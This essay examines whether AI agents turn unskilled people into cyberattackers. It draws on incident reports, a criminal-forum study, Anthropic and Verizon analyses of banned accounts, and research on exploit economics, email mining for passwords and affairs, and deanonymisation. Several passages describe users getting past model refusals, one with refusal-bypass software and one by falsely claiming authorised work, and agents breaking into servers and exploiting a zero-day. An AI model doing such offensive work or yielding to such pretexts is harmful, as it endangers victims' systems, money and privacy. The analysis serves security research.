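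Little is known about how skilled the Chinese-speaking hacker was. Short instructions could come from a beginner with nothing more to say or an expert who knows what to leave out. The hacker named preferred tactics, which points slightly towards an expert. The campaign is good evidence of how much one person can now attack, but weak evidence about novices.

The man in Addis Ababa and BabidiGhost are therefore the best examples of agent-equipped users who turned to crime. In both cases the agent did technical work that the person apparently could not have done. These cases are enough to support the second premise, which requires only that some such people attack others. They don't show that agents have added many attackers.

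### People who made mistakes

Mistakes in concealment exposed at least three of the four campaigns and several others. Kathir's *Researchers Discover Cybercrime Server Containing AI Tools, Phishing Kits and Stolen Data* (2026) describes how BlackHatSect0r also left a server open to the internet. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) is based on another open server. Its user scanned millions of targets and succeeded against more than 900, with support from Claude Code and OpenClaw. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a ransomware operation, also revealed by exposed machines, that targeted an estimated 62 organisations. People approved the agents' steps in that operation.

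The recorded cases are a sample of attackers who made mistakes, and it's hard to say which way this biases the sample. Beginners probably hide less well than professionals, which would make them overrepresented. Agents add to this effect because they keep a transcript of everything, while someone who spent a month running downloaded tools would leave much less for investigators to read.

But many beginners may never appear in the record. Someone who tries for an afternoon and fails gives a security company nothing to publish, and someone who attacks from an ordinary account may just lose the account. If there are many such people, the published cases understate how often beginners attempt attacks, though they may overstate their success rate.

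A related problem is that investigators treat poor concealment as evidence that an attacker is an amateur, so the mistake that gets someone into the sample also makes them look unskilled. But SOCRadar considered BlackHatSect0r skilled even though the group's server was also open. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes a single operator who got into nine Mexican government agencies with 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands by the AI. Researchers recovered that record from the operator's servers, but neither the recovery nor the small number of prompts shows how much the person knew.

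### What criminals tell one another

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines what people write on criminal forums, so its evidence does not depend on attackers exposing themselves. The researchers were wary of published case studies because security companies have an incentive to present small experiments by criminals as a major trend.

Their material came from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which has collected more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages over more than 15 years. They searched this collection for AI-related words and kept 97,895 threads dated from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to 10 December 2025. Two researchers read 3,203 of these closely. They chose 300 at random, 300 to cover the range of topics, and the rest because a language model flagged them as likely to concern coding with AI. One of the researchers also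 went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

The random threads showed that AI coding was a fairly small part of how forum members used AI. It would have looked like the main use if the study had included only the threads the language model selected. The model also put 106 threads in a category for people who had overcome a barrier with AI's help, but its detailed categories were almost always wrong, and Hughes and colleagues rightly don't use them. The study therefore has no reliable count of beginners who succeeded, which would have helped test the second premise.

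The forum posts were mostly discouraging for beginners. Low-skilled members found AI coding tools less useful than ready-made scripts. Experienced members used chatbots much as they had used search engines, to look up errors and write routine code. One member pointed out that people who can't program won't know which part of the code has broken and will struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it. When another member posted instructions for disguising malicious software with DeepSeek's help, someone replied that a threat analyst facing enemies like this would need to work only an hour a day.

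Hughes and colleagues also found no significant evidence that beginners had used chatbots sold for crime to learn or to build working tools, though forum members asked for free access and speculated about the future. The apparent developers of one product admitted that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT. Ways of getting around mainstream models' guardrails became harder to find after late 2024 and usually stopped working within a week.

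AI caught on mainly where criminals and petty hustlers already relied on automation and earned very little per attempt. They used it to fill websites with text for advertising revenue, run fake social media accounts, write e-books and keep romance scams going. Much of this still took a lot of manual work.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read another 575. From January, coding with Claude spread quickly on the forums, as it did in ordinary software companies. Members mostly used it for general programming rather than crime-specific tasks. Many newcomers complained, which the researchers take as further evidence that AI produces little of use without expertise. The agents mentioned on the forums mostly did dull administrative work or ran bots.

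The study found no evidence, up to mid-2026, of major structural change in the hacking side of this criminal world. This finding is about how the trade works as a whole, so it could still be true even if a few novices had each broken into hundreds of computers.

### Why skill may not have been the obstacle

Hughes and colleagues argue that beginners gained so little because people who wanted to commit crimes online could already get around a lack of skill. The argument about agents assumes that this lack was holding them back.

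In the 1980s and early 1990s, hackers were few and mostly built their own tools. Later they began to sell tools, but buyers found them hard to use and needed help. Eventually it became more profitable to sell hacking as a service. Now one group may specialise in getting into networks and sell the access, while another rents out a network of hijacked computers. Customers can pay to have a website knocked offline without knowing how the attack works. Since unskilled people can already buy such attacks, the change may be small if agents also let them carry out attacks.

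This point is strong for standard crimes, which have enough customers to support a business, but weaker for unusual ones. A seller designs a service for many customers, whereas the agents on Cairn could spend 23 hours on one company's systems. The boy at school could probably have paid someone years ago to disrupt Ruth and Daniel's internet connection. He would have had more trouble finding someone reliable to break into their router, and might have had to trust a criminal with his money and name.

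Newcomers to criminal forums want knowledge, but they want company, status and a sense of belonging just as much, and an AI tutor doesn't provide those. One member, annoyed by machine-written replies, said he came to the forum for human interaction. Hacker culture also prizes skill, and some members look down on people who let AI do the work.

However, this describes people who want to be hackers. Someone who only wants to read a former friend's messages may not care what hackers think. The study was very unlikely to observe such people, because it looked at places where people go to meet other hackers.

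The most convincing explanation is that breaking in is only part of the work. Someone who steals data has to find a buyer, persuade the buyer that the data are real, receive payment and move the money without being traced by the police. Hughes and colleagues consider these logistics a major barrier to running a large criminal business. After January 2026, they repeatedly saw forum members announce finished AI-built software and then complain that they couldn't make money from it. This fits what experts said at the workshop, that the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang was being accepted.

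The recorded cases fit it too. The man in Addis Ababa had access to 14 companies, but the logs contain no confirmation that he earned anything. BabidiGhost took over more than a thousand servers, but SOCRadar confirmed only that his phishing had captured payment details from at least seven cards. An agent can suggest extortion, but it doesn't give its user a reputation or a trustworthy buyer. But Claims Journal mentions a campaign with AI agents in which the attackers breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. The firm Gambit Security documented that campaign in September.

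Some amateurs may give up if they have trouble getting paid, but their earlier victims' data has already been stolen, whether or not anyone buys it. Trouble getting paid also won't deter attackers who aren't after money, like the boy at school.

Agents don't seem to make people better at hiding, either. The man in Addis Ababa revealed his home internet address, as well as his CV, while asking Claude to investigate a possible break-in on one of his own machines. Hughes and colleagues point out that police could also monitor offenders through chatbots. But in these cases exposure came only after the damage was done, and it didn't always end the attacks. When the company that supplied BabidiGhost's model revoked his access on 14 November, the agent on one server went silent, but he gave his last recorded order on the other server on 25 November.

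### Whether the cases and the study conflict

The dates explain part of the difference. Nearly all the threads the researchers read closely are from before 2026, when forum members mostly had chatbots. In the same period, RAND's participants with chatbots did poorly on challenges that an agent completed the following year. The extension to July 2026 covers the firewall campaign and probably most of what the man in Addis Ababa did. The attacks on company websites and BabidiGhost's recorded activity began after the extension ended.

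The forums are also open to anyone, so studying them misses invitation-only groups and people who talk privately or not at all. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this, and that some communities may have moved to services such as Discord and Telegram. But they argue that useful tools don't stay secret for long. If AI had made beginners capable, they would expect forum members to be selling guides, add-ons and technical support for it, as happened with earlier tools.

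This is a good argument about earlier tools, but agents may be different. Guides and technical support sold well because beginners got stuck, and a beginner with an agent can ask the agent. So the lack of a market for help could mean that agents don't work for beginners, or that they work well enough that beginners don't need it. The complaints from newcomers in 2026 favour the first explanation, at least up to July.

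A market like the one expected may be appearing now. Hughes and colleagues saw growing demand in 2026 for "skills", ready-made instructions that equip an AI for a particular task. BabidiGhost used a toolkit that a skilled group had also used. Bitsight, another company that sells threat information, reports growing criminal interest in coding agents, private prompts and stolen access to AI, although it has a commercial reason to draw attention to this.

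Hughes and colleagues think guardrails discouraged large-scale misuse, even though determined users could get round them. BabidiGhost's agent sent its model 5,779 requests in nine days, and the software he used to overcome refusals failed only 41 times. Hughes and colleagues can still be right, because recorded cases leave out everyone who met a refusal and gave up. However, the man in Addis Ababa got through with an ordinary claim to be doing authorised work, which suggests the barrier for others was sometimes quite low.

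A more basic problem is that a few striking cases can't give a rate of attack, because researchers would need to know how many unskilled people have agents and how many of them attack someone. Fagerland's search comes closest to a systematic sample, since he looked for every exposed copy of Cairn and not only those behind a known break-in. But it covers only one platform and the users careless enough to leave their copies exposed, and the hacker who made the news was the most active of about two dozen.

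A hypothetical example shows how the cases and the study could be consistent. Suppose agents make 100,000 more people able to attack, and one in 10,000 of them does. Those ten people would be almost impossible to notice on forums with many thousands of threads, but if each did as much as BabidiGhost, the ten would take over more than 10,000 servers in about a month. The number of attacks can therefore rise a great deal while the number of attackers hardly changes.

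The evidence so far supports a weak form of the second premise. A few people with limited skill have used agents to attack strangers, but there is no good evidence yet that large numbers have. Nothing in these four campaigns suggests that any of the attackers knew their victims personally, so they provide little evidence about whether the boy at school would act on his grudge.

### What would settle it

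AI companies hold some of the most useful data. They could take a random sample of accounts they closed for hacking and ask specialists to rate each user's skill from the first few requests. The specialists wouldn't be told whether the attack succeeded or how the company noticed it, so they wouldn't judge users' skill by the mistakes that exposed them. Anthropic has studied accounts it banned, but a company's own accounts don't cover people who run open-weight models themselves.

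Firms that clean up after break-ins could fill part of that gap. If they recorded signs of an agent in every case, including minor, routine ones, researchers could estimate what share of attacks involve agents and how that share changes from year to year. Decoy computers, which researchers leave open to record intruders, would also record attackers who hide well. Researchers would learn little from either source about the person directing the agent. Police and court records would help if they included whether first-time offenders had any technical background, but cases may take years to reach court.

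Repeating the forum study for the months after July 2026 would show whether newcomers still complain that agents don't work for them. Hughes and colleagues also recommend interviewing members, and looking at social media and at communities centred on AI rather than on crime. They suggest that the prices of services that make abusive images could indicate how well guardrails work. The price of hiring a hacker might be similarly informative, because it should fall if unskilled people can do the job themselves with an agent. It could also fall because agents make hired hackers faster, so researchers would need to know whether the number of customers was falling too.

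The clearest sign that agents were creating new attackers would be a rise in the share of offenders with no training and no history of computer crime. More attacks alone would not be enough, because existing criminals could be responsible for the whole increase. Evidence about people like the boy at school would have to come from schools, family courts and local police, because someone with a single target and nothing to sell has little reason to join a criminal forum.

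## Whether the attack surface stays the same

The third premise is that the new attackers, whoever they are, will exploit weaknesses that already exist. This is easiest to judge for someone like Ruth, who owns no agent and so has none of the weaknesses that an agent can add. Up to early 2026, attackers who used AI overwhelmingly relied on familiar methods. But a familiar method can exploit a flaw that nobody knew about, and later that year agents found and used such a flaw in a real attack. The premise is true if "exist" means that the weaknesses are already there, but increasingly doubtful if it means that defenders already know about them.

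### What attackers asked Claude to do

The best evidence about methods comes from accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking. Researchers used ATT&CK to classify what the users did. ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the non-profit MITRE compiles from real cases. It has 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network, avoiding detection or stealing data. Each tactic has a list of techniques for achieving it, such as guessing passwords or sending deceptive emails.

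Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 793 of these users, active between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50.

To see how unusual the techniques were, Verizon counted how many of the malicious programs and hacking tools on MITRE's list used each technique. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the 9,897 observations involved a technique with one known example or none. One of these rare techniques was tampering with the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. Most users wanted routine help, such as with disguising a file so that security software wouldn't recognise it. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect.

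In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts for Anthropic, using one more month of data than the earlier study. Their 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics, and all fitted existing ATT&CK categories. Two-thirds of the users had Claude's help with writing malicious software, but only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network. Anthropic supplied the data for both studies and most of the accounts are the same, so the second study doesn't independently confirm the first.

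Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up marks for the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Most of the shift was from low to medium risk, and in the data that Verizon used, less than 1% of users were at high or critical risk. Users also sought more help with networks they had already entered. Searches for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

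A user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least-skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

This gives some support to the first premise, that agents provide ability without skill. However, the score measures how worrying the activity was, not whether the attack worked. The choice of accounts may also have weakened the correlation, because Anthropic was probably less likely to notice unskilled users who did nothing alarming. The unskilled users in the sample may therefore be more dangerous than unskilled users in general.

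The most dangerous user was a state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, whose spying campaign the company disrupted in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users, but received the maximum risk score of 100. It stood out for orchestration, the way an attacker links many steps into one operation. The group connected Claude Code to freely available security-testing tools and let Claude run commands, steal passwords and decide what to do next, with people stepping in at only a few points. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of orchestration, so a defender who checked only which techniques the group used would have missed the main reason it was dangerous.

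### What the figures leave out

All of these accounts belonged to Anthropic's customers. The studies exclude people who used other models, including open-weight ones, and people Anthropic never noticed. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, devised the risk score themselves, and acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%.

Verizon compared the Claude data with its own records of break-ins, which cover organisations rather than households. Phishing made up 44% of the entry techniques that users researched with Claude, but the share of break-ins that began with phishing has barely changed in recent years. Verizon therefore suspects that AI isn't making phishing more successful against organisations. It couldn't measure fraud against individuals, such as the scam messages that Ruth and Daniel receive every week.

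For the third premise, these gaps matter less than the fact that ATT&CK classifies attackers' actions, not the flaws they exploit. Breaking in through a program that faces the internet counts as one technique, whether the attacker uses a ten-year-old flaw or one that an agent found that morning. Guru and colleagues also sorted the activity using the catalogue's own categories, so it isn't very surprising that everything fitted. Verizon similarly warns that its measure can identify techniques that are uncommon within ATT&CK, but not new ones. The two studies are good evidence that attackers with AI do familiar kinds of things, but they provide very little evidence about whether anyone already knew of the weaknesses.

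### Two ways to measure an attack surface

Another conclusion of the argument is that an ordinary user's attack surface stays the same. If an attack surface is a list of entry points, the effort an attack takes does not change it. Ruth's router is on the list whether an attack on it would take a specialist two weeks or an agent an hour. The list grows if she buys an internet-connected camera and shrinks if she closes an old account.

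A list is crude, though, because it counts a password-protected login page the same as a service that answers any stranger. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing proposed a more precise measure in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). They identified three kinds of resource an attacker could use: methods (the parts of a program that exchange data with the outside), channels (such as network connections) and untrusted data (such as files that outsiders can change). They weighted each resource by its damage potential divided by the effort needed to use it, then added up the results for each kind separately.

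Saving an attacker effort doesn't by itself enlarge the attack surface as Manadhata and Wing measure it. Their measure uses the ratio of potential damage to effort, but they estimate effort from the access rights someone needs to use a resource, such as no account, an ordinary account or an administrator's account. They don't count the attacker's time, money or expertise. The measure describes how a system is designed, so it gives the same result for a professional and a schoolboy.

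Suppose a router has two entry points. Either could give an intruder full control, so both score 5 for damage potential. The settings page requires the administrator's password, so it scores 5 for effort, and its ratio of damage to effort is 1. A remote-access service accepts connections from anyone, so it scores 1 for effort and its ratio is 5. The total is 6. If an agent reduces the work of attacking the service from 80 hours to one, the total is still 6, because anyone can still connect to the service. If effort were measured in hours of work, the service's ratio would be 80 times as large.

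| Change | List of entry points | Manadhata and Wing's measure | Damage divided by the attacker's time and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent makes a known attack cheaper | Same | Same | Larger |
| An attacker's agent finds an unknown flaw in a device the family already has | Same | Same | Larger |
| The manufacturer fixes a flaw | Same | Usually the same | Smaller |
| The family buys a camera that connects to the internet | Larger | Larger | Larger |

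Damage divided by the attacker's time and money comes closest to what most people want to know, but the threat model already includes that time and money. If the attack surface included them too, we could no longer ask whether either had changed without the other.

It seems better to keep the plain list and accept that the claim that the attack surface stays the same is weak. As long as Ruth adds nothing to the list, the claim is true almost by definition, and it would still be true if every device in her house became ten times easier to break into. It also covers only what she controls. Her bank and insurer may start using agents, which could give attackers new ways to reach her data.

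Attacks can change a lot while the system they target stays the same. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated system reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux, the operating system on most servers, and built 948 working exploits for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. The exploits let someone who already has limited access to a machine take full control of it. Linux had the same entry points after the run as before, and an attacker would still need that limited access first, so neither the list nor Manadhata and Wing's measure would change.

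### Flaws nobody had found

In a case that came to light in November 2026, agents running on Cairn, the platform behind the attacks on more than 100 company websites, tried for a day to break in and failed. Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, reports that they then exploited a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw with no fix yet, in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that they gained full control of a university server. Bailey (2026), in *CVE-2026-133968 AI Agent Zero-Day, Drupal, Rackspace*, writes that the agents found the flaw on their own and that Amazon links their operator to China.

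The flawed program was on the server before the agents looked for the flaw, so the attack surface hadn't changed. But no fix existed for the university to install. People can often remove a weakness once they know about it, but until then they can only limit who can reach the program and how much damage a break-in would do.

Earlier in the year, criminals had come close to using an AI-assisted zero-day on a large scale. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. According to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), the target was a popular web-based program for managing computers. Someone with a valid username and password could skip the second login step, because a developer had coded an assumption that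 contradicted the program's login rules. Google alerted the program's maker, and the warning may have prevented a mass attack. Manadhata and Wing's measure would have been misleading here, because it would have counted the access rights that the design required, while the real program required less.

Most publicly known examples of AI finding new flaws come from defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in version 148. In November, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reported another 81 previously unknown flaws in the browser.

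Some of these flaws could have affected ordinary people directly. One was in wolfSSL, security software used on billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked legitimate even to visitors who followed the usual advice to check a site carefully.

In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" from the project, because developers had fixed almost none of the flaws and Anthropic wouldn't release details. Anthropic said it was withholding details to give people time to install fixes, and that the volunteers who maintain much of this software were overwhelmed.

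Anthropic (2026) has since said that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and that developers had fixed 629 of them. It also said that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2%. Some caution is still reasonable because Anthropic engaged those firms itself, "confirmed" includes real flaws that someone else had already reported, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to developers without the outside check. But the company has now published details of flaws in Linux, LibreOffice and other widely used programs, so Schneier's complaint about secrecy is much weaker. The evidence that AI can find unknown flaws in important software is very strong.

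Most of these AI-discovered flaws are new examples of old mistakes. More than half of those with published records are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data outside the space it should use. Verizon points out that a well-known 1996 article explained how to exploit one common type.

These discoveries help Ruth only if the fixes reach her devices. If her browser updates itself, it will become safer as developers fix what AI finds, but her outdated router won't. Anthropic's list includes flaws in dnsmasq, a program that many home routers use to give devices their network addresses. If Ruth's router uses it, she won't get the fixes, but attackers can read the published descriptions, which can leave her more exposed than before. An attacker would probably need to be on the family's network already to use the more serious of these flaws, so it is less useful to a stranger than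 to someone who has the wifi password.

### Whether the Verizon finding still holds

The new discoveries don't refute Verizon's finding. The MONAI Label attack would probably count as a familiar technique because the agents exploited a software flaw, and one attack would barely change a figure based on thousands of observations. Verizon's data on Claude users end in February 2026, before Google announced its case in May. Verizon expected AI to make its conclusions outdated, and half-joked that its assessment "might be obsolete" by the time of publication.

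The finding is no longer a good reason to expect that attackers with AI will keep to weaknesses defenders know about, because the models improved so quickly. Most of the users Verizon examined had weaker models than the ones attackers could use by November.

However, known flaws probably still account for most attacks. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system that attacked real targets without human input, but the flaws it exploited already had fixes. BabidiGhost's agent stole an insurer's customer records through a flaw from 2023. Attackers have little reason to look for new flaws while old ones work, and even the MONAI Label agents turned to an unknown flaw only after failing for a day. If attackers look for new flaws only when old ones stop working, unknown flaws should become more common in attacks as defenders get better at fixing known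 ones. A more accurate premise would be that attackers will use existing weaknesses, mostly known ones at first.

### Devices nobody had thought worth attacking

MONAI Label, a niche tool for medical images, is also an obscure target. Few human attackers would have had a reason to study it, so its obscurity probably gave it some protection. If agents made obscure products worth the effort of attacking, that protection would disappear even though the list of entry points stayed the same.

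Attackers can use obscure devices in ways their owners never considered. Verizon scanned the internet between June and October 2025 and found 45,000 to 50,000 outdated wireless modems with control pages that anyone could reach. Organisations often install such modems to connect sensors at remote sites. Some still have their default passwords, and others have known flaws that nobody has fixed. Attackers take them over to hide where their attacks on other people come from, so even a modem that holds nothing worth stealing is useful to them.

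The entry points already existed. If the owners left the modems exposed because they thought nobody would bother with them, their threat model was wrong. Ruth and Daniel made a similar judgement when they put off dealing with their router until next year. They considered who might want their savings or files, but an attacker who only wants to relay traffic doesn't need to know who they are.

People can also leave things off the list. An old printer that the family has forgotten is still part of their attack surface if it is connected to the network. An agent that checks every device might find the printer before they do, and they would then learn that their attack surface had always been larger than they thought.

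The premise is hardest to defend for weaknesses that depend on what attackers can do. CERT/CC's account of vulnerabilities allows that a change in a system's surroundings can create one, and cheaper attacks could be such a change. Daniel's security questions are an example. A stranger might always have been able to work out the answers from public records and old social media posts, but hardly anyone would have spent an afternoon on it to get into one ordinary account. If an agent can do the research for a few dollars, the same questions no longer keep strangers out. The account-recovery page was on the family's list the whole time, so the attack surface is the same, but it would be a stretch to say this weakness already existed.

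## More attackers and cheaper attacks: which ordinary people become targets

The fourth premise is that more attackers and cheaper attacks change which protections matter most, which can be true only if they change an ordinary person's risk. Older research gives a good reason to doubt that they do. Most people have poor security and come to no harm, because robbing any one of them takes more effort than it is worth. Agents have greatly reduced that effort but not eliminated it, so risk probably rises most for people who were only slightly unprofitable to attack before. The number of attackers seems to matter less than the effort each attack takes, since many attackers use the same few models and are likely to fail in the same places.

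### Why careless people usually escaped

Around 2010, a survey found that 90% of people shared passwords between accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date. Yet fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year, according to estimates in Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). The two Microsoft researchers thought the explanation was economic.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. A scalable attack, such as spam, costs little more when it reaches twice as many people. A targeted attack takes some work on each person, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much. Herley's example is a spam campaign of 350 million emails that earned about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it cost as much as paying someone the minimum wage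 to spend an hour on each of 386 people.

To match the spammer, the targeted attacker would have to earn about 900,000 times as much per person. Personal details help, but far less than that. In one experiment, 72% of people fell for a phishing email tailored to them, compared with 16% for a generic one. An improvement of that size would increase the spammer's profit only if the tailoring added less than about two thousandths of a cent to the cost of each email.

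An attacker who targets individuals can still profit by choosing people worth far more than average, if their value is visible from outside. According to Herley's figures, fewer than 2% of Americans had above-average wealth, because a few people held so much of it. The other 98% were better suited to mass attacks such as spam.

Florêncio and Herley then worked through a famously bad password, the name of the family dog. Suppose 1% of people use it for their bank account, and a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attack then works on one person in a million. If 100 criminals try it, they all get into the same account and must split the money. With $100 in the account, each criminal makes an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person tried, and less if the bank reverses the payment.

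Somebody who uses the dog's name is therefore safe largely because most other people don't. The attacker can't tell them apart without trying everyone, and trying everyone costs too much. Florêncio and Herley concluded that people can all be sloppy, so long as they are sloppy in different ways. (They were considering strangers who want money, and deliberately left out jealousy and revenge.)

Agents threaten this protection because they can look for each person's particular weakness. A program that tries dogs' names as passwords on a million people will miss someone who uses a daughter's birthday, but an agent might find the birthday. How much this threatens ordinary people depends on how much it costs to run the agent.

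### Depth, breadth and a product with 10,000 users

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division in terms of depth and breadth. An attacker who goes for depth puts a lot of effort into one valuable target, such as a bank, while one who goes for breadth uses the same crude method on millions of people. Until recently almost nobody could do both, so the average person did not need to worry about a skilled, personal attack. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could make it possible to do both at once.

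Their model of an attack's value is simple:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The last cost depends only weakly on how many people use the product. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier, so criminals have concentrated on popular products.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker could get into 1,000 baby monitors of the same model and make $5 from each, or $5,000 in total. If finding a flaw and building the exploit takes $20,000 worth of a specialist's time, the attacker would lose $15,000. If an agent can do the same work for $1,000, the attacker would make $4,000. The agent might also search each family's files for something more valuable, raising the profit per victim to, say, $15 after the cost of the search.

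| Profit per victim | Specialist, $20,000 | Agent, $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $5, same method for everyone | −$15,000 | +$4,000 |
| $15, adapted to each victim | −$5,000 | +$14,000 |

In this example, the fall in cost matters more than the extra profit. At $5 a victim, the specialist needs 4,000 victims to break even and the agent needs 200. If one owner in ten is vulnerable, the smallest product worth attacking has 40,000 owners for the specialist and 2,000 for the agent.

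Carlini and colleagues had a model examine 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked the reports by hand and found that 19 of the flaws were real, three of them serious. One extension took instructions from a web address whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could have bought the address and changed what the extension's users saw on other sites. Only one of the developers they contacted replied, which suggests that people who use obscure products may wait a long time for a fix.

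The search cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. That was still too much for flaws with so few potential victims, since companies with millions of users paid an average reward of only $501 for the same general kind of flaw. The model also could not turn the flaws into working exploits.

Agents can now do that step. OpenAI's system did it for Linux at about $1,270 per exploit. That cost would still rule out attacks on most products with 1,000 users, but perhaps not on the baby monitor.

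### What a thief can learn from someone's email

Ransomware works on so many people because nearly everyone wants their files back. An attacker could often make more money with a threat tailored to the victim, but somebody would have to read everything on the computer to find one.

Carlini and colleagues tested how well models could do this reading on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first searched for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its results were correct. The scan cost $1.50 with the conventional tool and about $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models.

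The models therefore found twice as many passwords for at least 40 times the price. According to Carlini and colleagues, the extra expense would be worthwhile if a password were worth more than 40 cents. But Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* argues that most non-bank passwords are worthless to thieves, and that thieves can get money from only a minority of bank passwords. People also email passwords much less often now than in Enron's day, so the comparison between the tools is more informative than the totals.

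Blackmail requires more understanding. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of each employee's emails at once and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. It correctly inferred from hints spread over many messages that one man was having an affair with a colleague. No other model they tried could do this reliably. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, which a blackmailer would have had to recover from that one man to break even.

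But the price was already falling quickly. GPT-4o mini found the passwords better than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price. If the search for affairs became cheaper by the same factor, reading all 150 people's mail would cost tens of dollars, and a single small payment could cover it.

Speakers of languages that criminals' tools handled badly may have been safer for that reason alone, and they might also lose some of that protection. When the researchers translated a sample of the documents, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords in the Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin versions, less than a tenth of what it found in English. The model's results varied by only about 6% between languages.

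In the other test, models went through 540 photos from one researcher's phone. They found relatives' names, addresses and dates of birth, and medical details from a scanned invoice. Ruth and Daniel have worried only about losing their photographs. Their new backup disk would let them ignore a criminal who locked the files, but not one who threatened to publish them.

### Whether a beginner could do the same

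Carlini and colleagues assumed the attacker was a criminal group that could already write ransomware or run large phishing campaigns. Most of their experiments start after the group has got into the victim's computer or account.

Beginners can do almost all of the reading, because someone who has another person's mailbox needs no technical skill to ask a model what is in it. Their ability to break in depends on the target, but BabidiGhost's agent showed that they sometimes can. The profit formula fits beginners least well, because they may never collect the profit, since cashing out is hard even for experienced criminals.

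Banks' security checks are part of the reason. In another experiment, a model navigated a real bank's website and filled in a $500 transfer for about $3. The bank requires a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient, which would stop this kind of theft however well the model handled the website.

Criminals can tolerate more errors from a model than legitimate businesses can. A criminal whose model fails against 10% of victims loses about 10% of the takings, whereas a bank could not let a model run its accounts if it got 10% of them wrong.

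### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Before attacking a particular person, a criminal may need to find out who they are. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether agents could identify people from what they had written under a pseudonym. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers, gave an agent a summary of each person's posts, and told it to search the web.

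The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each search cost $1 to $4, so each correct answer cost about $1.50 to $6. A human investigator might have needed hours. Lermen and colleagues note that the agent relied on the same clues a skilled investigator would have used, so the main change is the cost.

People who link to their own CVs were not trying very hard to hide, and the researchers say these profiles were much easier to identify than most. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists, got two wrong, and gave no answer for the rest. Nobody could fully verify those matches because the scientists were anonymous.

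The subject matter also makes a large difference to how easily accounts can be linked, because someone who writes only about films reveals much less than someone who writes about work. Using a separate method built for large databases, Lermen and colleagues matched 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile while keeping 99% of their guesses correct, compared with 0.1% for an older technique. The new method linked only 2.8% of accounts belonging to the same person in different film discussion groups on Reddit.

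If Ruth complained anonymously about a client on a bookkeepers' forum, an agent might be able to identify her from a few details about her town and the client's business. Few people would have paid an investigator to find out who wrote the complaint, but the client might well spend $4 on an agent. If the agent named the wrong person, an angry client who trusted it could blame another bookkeeper.

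### Who becomes worth the trouble

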